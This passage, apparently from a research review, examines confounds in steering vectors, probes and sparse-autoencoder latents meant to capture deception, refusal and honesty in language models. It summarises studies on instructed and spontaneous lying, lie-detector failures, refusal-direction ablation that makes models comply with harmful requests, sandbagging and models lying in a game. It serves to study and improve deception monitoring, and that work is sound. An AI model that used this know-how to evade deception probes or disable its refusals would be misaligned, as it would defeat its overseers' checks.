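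h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃ + …

Averaging over the prompts that show the concept (P) and those that lack it (N), then subtracting, gives

v = Σₖ (average cₖ on P − average cₖ on N) uₖ

A concept cancels out only if it is equally strong, on average, in both sets of prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces chance differences between the sets, but not systematic differences in how researchers wrote them.

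Suppose researchers want a "deception" direction. In P they tell the model to play a swindler, and in N they ask it for ordinary help. Compared with N, the activations on P contain 1 more unit of deception, 2 more of playing a part, and 1 more of negative tone. If these three directions are perpendicular, the difference v has length √(1² + 2² + 1²) = √6. Its cosine with deception (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Its cosine with playing a part is 2/√6, or about 0.82, so "playing a part" would be the better single label.

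Like the "malice" alarm, v would make a poor monitor. When rescaled to length one, it gives a reading of about 2.04 on an honest reply in the voice of a grumpy pirate (2 units of playing a part and 1 of negative tone), but only 0.41 on a cheerful lie that the model tells without being instructed to (1 unit of deception).

Published prompt sets have similar problems. For "truthfulness", Venkatesh and Kurapath contrast a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible-sounding details about it. A model that invents details on request is following instructions, which is not the same as lying. In image generators, the unintended change is visible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an "age" direction built from prompts like "young woman" and "old man", which also changes the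 person's gender.

### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Much of the research on deception has the confound from the worked example, because the easiest way to make a model lie is to tell it to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common design. Researchers feed the model a factual statement as if it were the model's own reply, once after a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for dishonesty. They then train a probe to identify from the activations which prompt came first. The reply is the same in both cases, so the probe can't rely on its wording. But the instruction is the only difference, so the probe could just as accurately be labelled "told to be dishonest".

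Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a reason to lie but didn't tell it to. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. GPT-4.1 mini classified the spontaneous replies as honest or deceptive.

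Luikham computed a direction from each set. Averaged over the tokens of the reply at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions, so they share something. If the shared part is deception, and both fabrication directions contain the same amount of it, each has a cosine of √0.519 ≈ 0.72 with deception, and about half of its squared length is something else. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

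Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed replies than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 98.0% of instructed replies, compared with 93.4% of new spontaneous ones. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% on spontaneous replies. Transfer was much worse when probes also had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed replies identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications, although they identified all the fabrications in the instructed set.

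For steering, the directions from the last prompt token worked best. Luikham applied them at layers 19 to 32, and the judge scored the replies for fabrication from 0 to 100:

| Scenario and intervention | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given a reason to lie, direction added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9 to 7.3 |
| Told to be honest, direction added | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
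| Told to fabricate, direction subtracted | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7 to 92.3 |

The model seldom fabricated spontaneously, so Luikham also looked at just the scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 96.55% of these fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction turned 86.2%. Those percentages match 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios, a difference of three. Random directions flipped 35% on average, which is high for a control, perhaps because some of these lies were borderline and any disturbance could change them. The random directions also disturbed the model less. They raised perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 4.81 to at most 5.21, while the other two directions raised it to 7.28 and 8.11. Extra disturbance may therefore partly explain why those two directions flipped more lies than random ones, but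 it probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the steered answers stayed coherent and adding the same directions made the model lie far more.

The steering results for the instructed direction hardly distinguish "deception" from "told to be deceptive", although they look like the most impressive evidence for the first label. Luikham built this direction by contrasting orders to deceive with orders to be honest. Adding it might make the model act as if it had been ordered to lie, and subtracting it might make the model act as if it had been ordered to be honest. That would explain the observed effects, even in scenarios that contain no such order.

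The spontaneous set provides better evidence because its prompts never mention lying. A probe trained on it still detects instructed lies, and subtracting its direction makes the model lie much less when told to. An instruction to lie in the set's prompts can't explain these results. However, the label "departs from the facts in the prompt" fits both experiments as well as "deception" does, because in both sets the prompt states the truth and the deceptive reply contradicts it or leaves it out. A careless mistake could distinguish the two labels, since it departs from the facts without being deceptive, but neither set includes one.

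The near-zero cosines at the last prompt token also cast doubt on the label, since the steering directions came from that token and two nearly perpendicular directions can't both be close to a single deception direction. The reported cosines are for layer 35, however, so the directions could be closer in the layers that Luikham steered. A probe trained on spontaneous scenarios at the same token was right only 53.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Steering with the spontaneous direction can evidently change whether the model lies, even though the direction comes from a token where the activations barely predict whether it will. These results come from one model, with scenarios written by another, and need repeating elsewhere.

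*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight lie-detection probes from earlier work on three sets of questions, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and a suspected confound. In the first, the model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. In the second, earlier examples make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Every probe failed at least one of these tests, and many strongly tracked whether the reply followed instructions or how likely it was.

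Von Klinski and colleagues also count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Even if a "deception" probe ought to ignore such lines because an actor deceives nobody, it still shouldn't score "[11]" higher than "(13)".

### Correct reasoning, or just the word "contradiction"?

A confound can also come from the model's own pattern of mistakes. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right about nearly all the entailments and wrong about all 4,957 contradictions.

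To fix this, they subtracted the model's average activation on questions it got wrong from its average on questions it got right. The result might be called a "correct reasoning" direction, but it also contains whatever distinguishes entailments from contradictions, because nearly all of the questions the model got right were entailments and all of those it got wrong were contradictions.

Steering only on contradictions raised accuracy to 100%. Applying the same steering to 500 entailments reduced accuracy on them from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. A test on unrelated trivia would not have revealed this damage, since "contradiction" is never an answer to a trivia question.

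Two further checks support the label "says 'contradiction'". Adding a constant to that word's score gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the answer token produced the full improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning produced none. But by the paper's formula, the direction should point from contradictions towards entailments, so it isn't clear why adding it made the model say "contradiction". The paper's description of the results at lower strengths also conflicts with its table. The collapse on entailments is more dependable, since it recurred in five random samples.

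A "deception" direction, for example, would also capture denial if most of the lies in its prompts were denials and most of the honest answers were admissions. Steering against it would then make the model admit to things, including things it hadn't done.

### Directions that depend on the format

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined a confound in multiple-choice prompts. They used NormBank, a dataset that classes behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. In the prompts they used to build directions, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. On these prompts, a direction meant to make the model favour "expected" over "taboo" could just as well be a direction from the letter A to the letter C.

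They kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. The table shows how far steering moved the model towards the letter that used to stand for the target, and how far towards the target's meaning. The figures are differences in log-likelihood, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
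|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as before) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the last two rows every letter has a new meaning, and steering moves the model slightly away from the answer it was supposed to favour. Testing only the original lettering would have shown a large effect towards the intended answer. The directions probably also carry some meaning, because if steering only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount, the last two entries in the right-hand column would be about −1.5.

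The effect carries over to other option labels. When Gao and colleagues used X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3 instead, a direction that had pushed the model toward C pushed it toward Z or 3, wherever that option appeared in the list. "Third option" therefore describes the direction better than "the letter C".

This doesn't happen on every task. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. One possible reason is that the letter effect appears mainly in later layers, and Gao and colleagues steered in the middle layers on this dataset but about three quarters of the way through the model on NormBank. Researchers can also easily avoid this confound by assigning the letters at random for each pair of prompts, so that they average out. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) describes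 this as part of the usual recipe for Contrastive Activation Addition.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that format also affects directions that aren't made by subtracting one set of prompts from another. They gave models examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms, and made a direction by adding up the average outputs of the attention heads that did most to produce the right answer. They did this with open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the directions from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

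They then steered Llama 3.1 70B with each of the three directions, all of which could be labelled "antonym", on a prompt that ended with "salty". The direction from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The direction from French questions instead made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely. The direction from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because its source prompts put answers in brackets.

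Opiełka and colleagues also built directions from the heads whose outputs were most similar for the same relation across formats. These directions raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But they usually steered less strongly than the first kind when the formats matched, and they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. In all four models, the top five heads for strong steering and the top five for consistency did not overlap. This matters for labelling because researchers often pick the direction that steers best on prompts like those used to build it, which may favour directions that carry the format as well as the concept.

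### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

Even when prompt formats are well matched, researchers must choose which tokens to read activations from. The best-known example is the "refusal" direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, using the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

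Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and accept nearly all harmless ones, so contrasting the two kinds of request confounds harm with refusal. Steering didn't separate harm from refusal. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", which fits both "refusal" and "danger" as labels. Arditi and colleagues said that "refusal direction" was a functional description, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing easy to name.

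Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they were closer to those of other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests at the first of these tokens and to other refused requests at the second. The model seems to encode harmfulness first and refusal afterwards.

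The team therefore computed a "harmfulness" direction at the first of these tokens and a "refusal" direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) later used the same two positions and computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. One contrast can produce two quite different directions, so the prompts alone don't determine what a direction should be labelled.

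Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers. They asked the model whether each request, such as a user's wish to make a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

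The bomb example is more informative. Zhao and colleagues report that the unsteered model answers "Certainly", and that adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, so this result is strong evidence against the label "harm". The direction could instead represent a decision to decline, or it could just promote words that often begin a refusal, such as "No".

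*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection that the test also answers. Activations at the later token may still track harm, and the model may accept some harmful requests because it misjudges them. That would explain the clusters, but not why steering along the refusal direction makes the model say that a bomb is harmless.

The evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harmfulness is weaker than the evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. Harmful requests tend to mention crimes, weapons and drugs, and steering along a direction that represents those subjects could also make the model answer "Certainly". Testing with news reports and history questions about crime would help to distinguish harmfulness from subject matter. The team also found that the harmfulness direction may vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction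 is more uniform, so the label "harmfulness" may cover several directions.

### Removing the confounds

The most obvious fix is to match the prompts so that only the concept differs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *AutoLexSteer* builds directions between related words by asking the model to guess a word from a list of clues. For the direction from "treasury" to "bank", both lists include "money" and "finance", but the "bank" list adds "teller" and "account", while the "treasury" list adds "bonds" and "reserve". One filter drops pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, and about 130 of every 500 pairs remain after all the filters.

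Matching works best when changing a single word changes which concept a sentence expresses. Even then, a direction from the chef sentences might represent the words "happy" and "sad" rather than the emotions. A lie is harder to match because it has to differ from the truth in content or in circumstances. For instance, using the same reply after two different system prompts removes the difference in content but leaves the difference in instructions.

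Von Klinski and colleagues instead put the true and the false reply after the same system prompt, such as one that tells the model to be a staunch flat-earther. The prompt is therefore no clue to which reply is true. But the model would rarely give the true reply in that role, so the true reply is now also the one that is unlikely and goes against the prompt. These pairs are a demanding test for an existing probe, but using them to find a new direction would replace one confound with two others.

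Another remedy is to combine several kinds of prompt. Suppose that each kind contributes 1 unit of deception and 2 units of its own confound, and that all the confounds are perpendicular to deception and to each other. Averaging k such directions keeps the deception at 1 but shrinks the confounds to 2/√k in total, so the cosine with deception is

1 / √(1 + 4/k)

This is 0.45 for one kind of prompt, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. The calculation is optimistic because the kinds of prompt researchers think of tend to share confounds. For example, Luikham's instructed and spontaneous scenarios both state the truth in the system prompt, so averaging their directions would not reduce the component for "departs from the facts in the prompt". The calculation also assumes that the concept has the same direction in every format. If it doesn't, the average may not represent anything the model uses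 in any format.

A variant adds counterexamples for a confound that researchers already suspect. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction. The probe passed all three of their tests and separated true from false replies better overall than the eight earlier probes. Its training was designed to break the link between truth and obedience, so passing the other two tests is more impressive than passing the one for obedience. The probe could still fail on a confound that nobody has thought of.

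Researchers can also remove a confound from a finished direction v by subtracting (v·c)c, where c is a unit vector for the confound. Ablation does the same to an activation. In the worked example, removing "playing a part" leaves equal amounts of deception and negative tone, which raises the cosine with deception from 0.41 to 0.71. Removing tone as well would raise it to 1. Luikham similarly removed the direction that distinguished the two settings, and the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions rose. Yuan and Vlachos suggest removing the directions that raise the scores of the answer words.

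The trouble is that c usually comes from contrastive prompts too, and can have confounds of its own. Suppose that the characters in the role-play prompts are often liars, so that the researchers' estimate of "playing a part" is really 0.6 deception and 0.8 playing a part. Its dot product with v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 times the estimate leaves

−0.32 deception + 0.24 playing a part + 1 negative tone

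The "cleaned" direction points slightly away from deception and consists almost entirely of tone. It could still do well on a test where the deceptive speakers are also rude.

### Can a sparse autoencoder list the ingredients?

Using an SAE to look for unanticipated confounds in a contrastive direction can mislead, because the latents that activate most strongly may not depend on the direction. Mayne and colleagues fed an SAE a "corrigibility" direction (willingness to accept correction), built from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. The two strongest latents were 4888, with an activation of 95.04, and 15603, with 36.34. When they fed in a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts, the same two latents were strongest, at 89.06 and 35.94.

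The cause is b, the constant in the encoder's formula. Ordinary activations share some components whatever the text is about, and training sets b to cancel their effect. For latent 4888, these shared components contribute a large negative number, so b is a large positive one. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds b, so the latent fires strongly. Making the direction longer doesn't help, because it can't restore the missing components.

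A separate problem is that SAE latents can't have negative activations, but the direction should contain a negative amount of any latent that fires more on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative set, so the SAE would leave out about half of the relevant latents.

Some of those negative amounts show up in the SAE's decomposition as positive amounts of other latents. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517, which rarely fired on either set. Moving away from 14004 therefore looks like moving towards 3517, so the decomposition includes 3517. Anyone who relied on 3517's label would describe the steering direction by something that was almost absent from the prompts.

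Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the activations for each prompt, then subtracting the resulting latent activations. The SAE would then process only ordinary activations, and negative differences would be preserved. A confound such as role-play could show up as a latent that fires far more on one set of prompts than on the other. They had not yet tested the method, and they note that each comparison would combine the reconstruction errors of two activations. The resulting list of latents would also be only as reliable as their labels, including any "deception" label.

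## Do latents labelled "deception" represent deception?

Early results suggested that clamping SAE latents could make a model more honest. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have done so. When they clamped a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum just before the reply, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

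In late 2025, two studies steered "deception" latents in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and got results that are hard to reconcile. In one study, steering the latents had almost no effect on whether the model lied in a game, but in the other it seemed to control how honest the model was about whether it was conscious.

### Did both studies steer the same latent?

Two teams used a dictionary of about 65,000 latents from the interpretability company Goodfire and its automatic labels. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, scheming, identity and similar subjects. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) show results for six latents related to deception and role-play.

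Both studies list a latent called "tactical deception and misdirection methods". It is probably the same latent in both, since the model, the supplier and the rather specific label all match. But neither paper gives its index number, and different latents can share a label, as the three called "references to coffee" did.

The teams also describe the intervention differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues say a setting of −1 suppresses a latent completely, while Berg and colleagues say they add a scaled version of it. Goodfire describes the basic operation as setting the latent's value. If −1 only switches a latent off, a failure to stop a lie is weaker evidence against the latent's label, because the latent may not have been active anyway.

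### Lying about being a slug

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden team tries to get its leader elected. Each model reads an invented transcript in which it is the hidden leader. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The steering experiments replaced the political parties with snails and slugs. Llama was the leader of the slugs and told the other players that it was a snail. It kept lying whether the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was turned down to −1 or up to +1. None of the other deception latents produced an honest answer when turned all the way down. By contrast, turning down a latent labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

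The banana result shows that the steering tool works, but it isn't a fair comparison. A banana latent passes if the model stops talking about bananas, so the equivalent test for a deception latent is whether the model stops talking about deception. "I am a Snail" is a lie that doesn't mention deception, so the experiment is evidence against the label "makes the model lie" but not against the label "deception as a topic".

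DeLeeuw and colleagues also ran only 2 to 30 games per model, had no paid computing, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They call their findings preliminary and say most of the samples are too small for statistical inference. They don't report how many games they steered with each latent. The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so, as they acknowledge, the game can't show that a model would lie spontaneously. Luikham's instructed and spontaneous directions give some reason to think the difference between instructed and spontaneous lying matters.

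An appendix lists three exceptions to the negative result. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the text. Raising the latent "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum made the model confess in the style of a public apology. One latent, "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Judged by its effect on lying, the grammatical latent fits the label "honesty" better than any of the deception latents fits the label "deception". DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that steering sometimes changed the wording of a lie without removing it, and suggested that the latents may affect how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives.

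A separate test measured which of Gemma 2's latents fired on lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire on most of the examples, and only one latent, about secrecy, fired reliably. Some of the examples were GPT-4's false reports about insider trading, from an earlier study by Scheurer and colleagues. Gemma was reading another model's lies in those examples, so the result shows that the latents failed to recognise deception, but it doesn't show whether they fire when Gemma itself lies.

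The study's positive result also has a labelling problem. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that the latents as a group, without their labels, could separate "deceptive" from "compliant" responses to 149 prompts about insider trading. But the "deceptive" responses were those that carried out the trade, and the "compliant" ones were those that refused. Placing the order is illegal, but it isn't a lie. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that the method distinguished orders from refusals.

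### Claims of consciousness

Berg and colleagues first found a prompt that makes chat models describe experiences. It tells the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After this prompt, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini reported subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After prompts about Roman history or ideas about consciousness, or with no such prompt, nearly all of them denied it. (Claude 4 Opus was an exception and often reported experience anyway.)

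They then gave Llama the self-focus prompt and asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", telling it to answer honestly, directly and authentically. In each trial they steered two to four randomly chosen deception and role-play latents together. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the latents, at settings between −0.6 and −0.4, and in 16% when they amplified them by the same amount.

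This seems surprising, because if a model's claims to be conscious were just role-play, amplifying role-play should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues infer that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* being conscious. To check whether the latents are related to honesty in general, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the latents suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression produced more truthful answers in 28 of 29 categories. They suggest that the latents may belong to a "domain-general honesty axis".

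They also ran two controls. Under the other prompts, the model claimed experience in none of the 20 trials per condition, whichever way they steered. Steering also had little effect on content that models are trained to avoid, such as violence and self-harm, so they argue that suppressing the latents doesn't simply undo safety training.

The argument assumes that amplifying a "role-play" latent makes the model play a role, and that amplifying a "deception" latent makes it deceive. But a latent that detects pretence could have the opposite effect on these answers. Amplifying the "primary" latent made Gemma write as if it had just read that word. Amplifying a latent that detects role-play might similarly make Llama respond as if the conversation so far had been role-play. If someone then asks for an honest answer, the natural reply is that Llama isn't really conscious.

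The sample answers fit this reading well. With the latents amplified, one answer was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness." Others mentioned fabrication, simulation and the appearance of introspection. These answers are about pretence, and nothing in them suggests that the model is hiding a belief that it is conscious.

A few answers go further and say that the model denies awareness because it was trained to. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training shapes what models say about consciousness more than any underlying state does. That may well be right, but a denial learned in training can still be true. These answers also may not reveal why the model denies awareness, because models produce explanations on demand. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had models pick an option by random sampling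 and found that their later explanations followed whichever option had come up.

### Honesty and its rivals

The table compares the main results from the two studies with four accounts of what raising the latents does. The comparison assumes that the studies steered broadly the same thing.

| What raising the latents does | Fewer claims of consciousness | Lower TruthfulQA scores | Lowering them doesn't stop lies in the game |
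|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model dishonest | only if the denials are lies | yes | no |
| Makes the model treat the conversation as pretence | yes | yes | unclear |
| Replaces terse answers with detached explanation | yes | unclear | yes |
| Makes the model reluctant to say yes | yes | no | yes |

The label "pretence" fits the results slightly better than "dishonesty". A model that takes a conversation for fiction or a game has less reason to answer accurately, which could explain the TruthfulQA scores. Pretence could also explain the results of the safety control. On a scale from 1 to 5, the toxicity of the model's answers rose from 1.00 with the latents suppressed to 2.05 with them amplified, and bias in political answers rose from 1.35 to 1.90. Berg and colleagues see no systematic effect in these results, which come from 20 trials each. But no category's score fell, and a model may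 be more willing to write something nasty in fiction. Because this label was chosen to fit these results, it needs a new test. For example, researchers could amplify the latents during an ordinary conversation about tax and ask the model whether it is playing a part.

The explanation that the latents affect only writing style should also be tested. The self-focus prompt includes an instruction to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". With the latents suppressed, typical answers were "Yes. I am." and "I am here, now. Present.", which follow this instruction. With them amplified, the model wrote longer explanations about programs and algorithms. If the latents affect only style, steering would have the largest effect after the self-focus prompt, because no other prompt includes the instruction. Berg and colleagues found this pattern. "Hedging" and "evasion" are less plausible labels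 for the latents, because most of the amplified answers are flat denials.

Even if the latents controlled sincerity, the model's answers wouldn't show that it is conscious, and Berg and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They point out that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play. Suppressing role-play latents would then not stop the imitation.

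A model's reports about itself can also change without its behaviour changing. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a deception direction shifted a measure of the model's self-report. But the judge's score for deceptive behaviour stayed within 1.4 points of its unsteered values of 2.1 and 6.7 on two sets of prompts unlike those used to find the direction. Researchers who only asked the model about itself would miss that difference.

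### What the missing baselines could change

For both main results, Berg and colleagues compare suppression with amplification. They don't state how often the unsteered model claimed to be conscious, or how it scored on TruthfulQA. Suppose it scored 0.60 on TruthfulQA. Both interventions would then have made it less truthful, and suppression would merely have done less damage. If it scored 0.44, suppression did nothing. Only a score below 0.44 would mean that suppressing the latents made the model more truthful. (The judge also had to call every answer either "truthful" or "deceptive", so an honest mistake counted as deception.)

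They report no results for random latents either. That omission matters because other latents in Goodfire's dictionary have had surprising effects. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* describes an attempt to undo sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A system prompt had reduced Llama's accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Some latents with relevant labels restored part of the lost accuracy, but so did a latent for Japanese emoticons. One explanation is that the questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Any disturbance that made the model guess at random would therefore recover

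(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 22%

of its lost accuracy, with no effect on its honesty.

Random latents probably wouldn't reproduce Berg and colleagues' whole result, because suppression and amplification had very different effects, while a mere disturbance should do roughly the same thing in both directions. But even a clearly stronger effect than that of random latents wouldn't show that the label is correct. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, removing 200 selected latents affected a model's refusals by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than removing random groups of 200. As the title indicates, the intervention was inducing hallucinations, although the effect looked like better judgement about when to refuse.

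Third, both studies count final answers, which can hide large effects. In Berg and colleagues' experiment, the odds of a yes were 24 to 1 with suppression (48 of 50 trials) and about 0.19 to 1 with amplification (8 of 50), a ratio of 126. If suppression accounts for half of that change on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the odds by about 11. Suppose that, after the Roman history prompt, the unsteered model would claim to be conscious once in 1,000 trials. If suppression multiplied those odds by 11 too, the rate would be about 1.1%, and there would still be an 80% chance of seeing no claims in 20 trials. The zeros under the other prompts therefore don't show that steering works only after the self-focus prompt.

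The same calculation limits what we can conclude from the negative result in the game. If Llama normally lies in 999 games out of 1,000, dividing the odds of a lie by 11 leaves it lying in 98.9% of games, and DeLeeuw and colleagues would have seen no difference. Both teams could have learned much more from the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

### Would the model say yes to anything?

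Berg and colleagues word their main question in only one way, and answering "yes" always means claiming to be conscious. Suppressing the latents might just make the model more likely to agree. The model never agreed under the other prompts, which is some evidence against this, but a tendency to agree can depend on the prompt.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) studied whether models can detect steering. Lederman and Mahowald told a model that they would inject a "thought" into its activations on half of the trials, steered it towards a concept such as "bread", and asked whether it noticed anything. To check for a general bias towards yes, they also steered the models while asking 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs. Without steering, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B answered no to 18 of them. Steering produced many yes answers to only one of those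 18, with the model claiming a special interest in fruit 22.7% of the time.

They then asked false questions in the same format as the main experiment. They told Qwen, for example, that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands. At one setting, the steered model said that it could feel its hands 29% of the time. At the same setting it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, which it never did without steering. Blunt questions had largely missed this bias. (Part of the contrast comes from averaging. The rates for the blunt questions cover 15 layers and five strengths, while 29% and 16.3% come from one layer and the highest strength.)

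Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detect something, because at those layers the models reported injected thoughts more often than hands or cows. Their controls suggest a similar test for Llama. After the self-focus prompt, researchers could suppress the deception latents and ask the model whether it has hands. They could also ask the reversed question, "Are you entirely without subjective experience?" If suppression makes the model sincere, and the model represents itself as conscious, it should answer no to both. If suppression makes the model agreeable, it should answer yes to both.

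### When keeping a secret counts as deception

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for a whole deception circuit, a set of latents that influence one another, in the small model Qwen3-4B. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, instead of reconstructing the activations they are given. Transcoders let researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers.

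The prompts give the model a secret word, such as "xhf2l1jk", and tell it to keep the word hidden. A user then asks for the word. The answer counts as deceptive if the model doesn't reveal it, even if the model openly says "I can't share that". A better name for this behaviour would be "keeping a secret when told to". The latents' labels also fit that name better than "deception". Of the 112 entries in the list of "deception features" (108 without repeats), only two mention deception. Most are about secrecy, hiding or privacy, and several are about revealing things.

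Lim and colleagues then steered with the ten latents that appeared in the most prompts. Steering them down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Steering them up made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it. The second effect is the opposite of what we would expect if the latents represented either deception or secrecy.

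To test whether the chosen latents had an unusual effect, the paper compares them with a null distribution, which shows the results to expect if they were no different from other latents. This distribution came from 100 groups of ten latents from the same list, excluding the top ten. The chosen group had a stronger effect than these controls, with a reported p < 0.001. A second test compared the pair "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" with the 28 possible pairs among the other eight latents. Steering the pair down exposed the secret word in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the control pairs. Steering the pair up hid it in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the controls.

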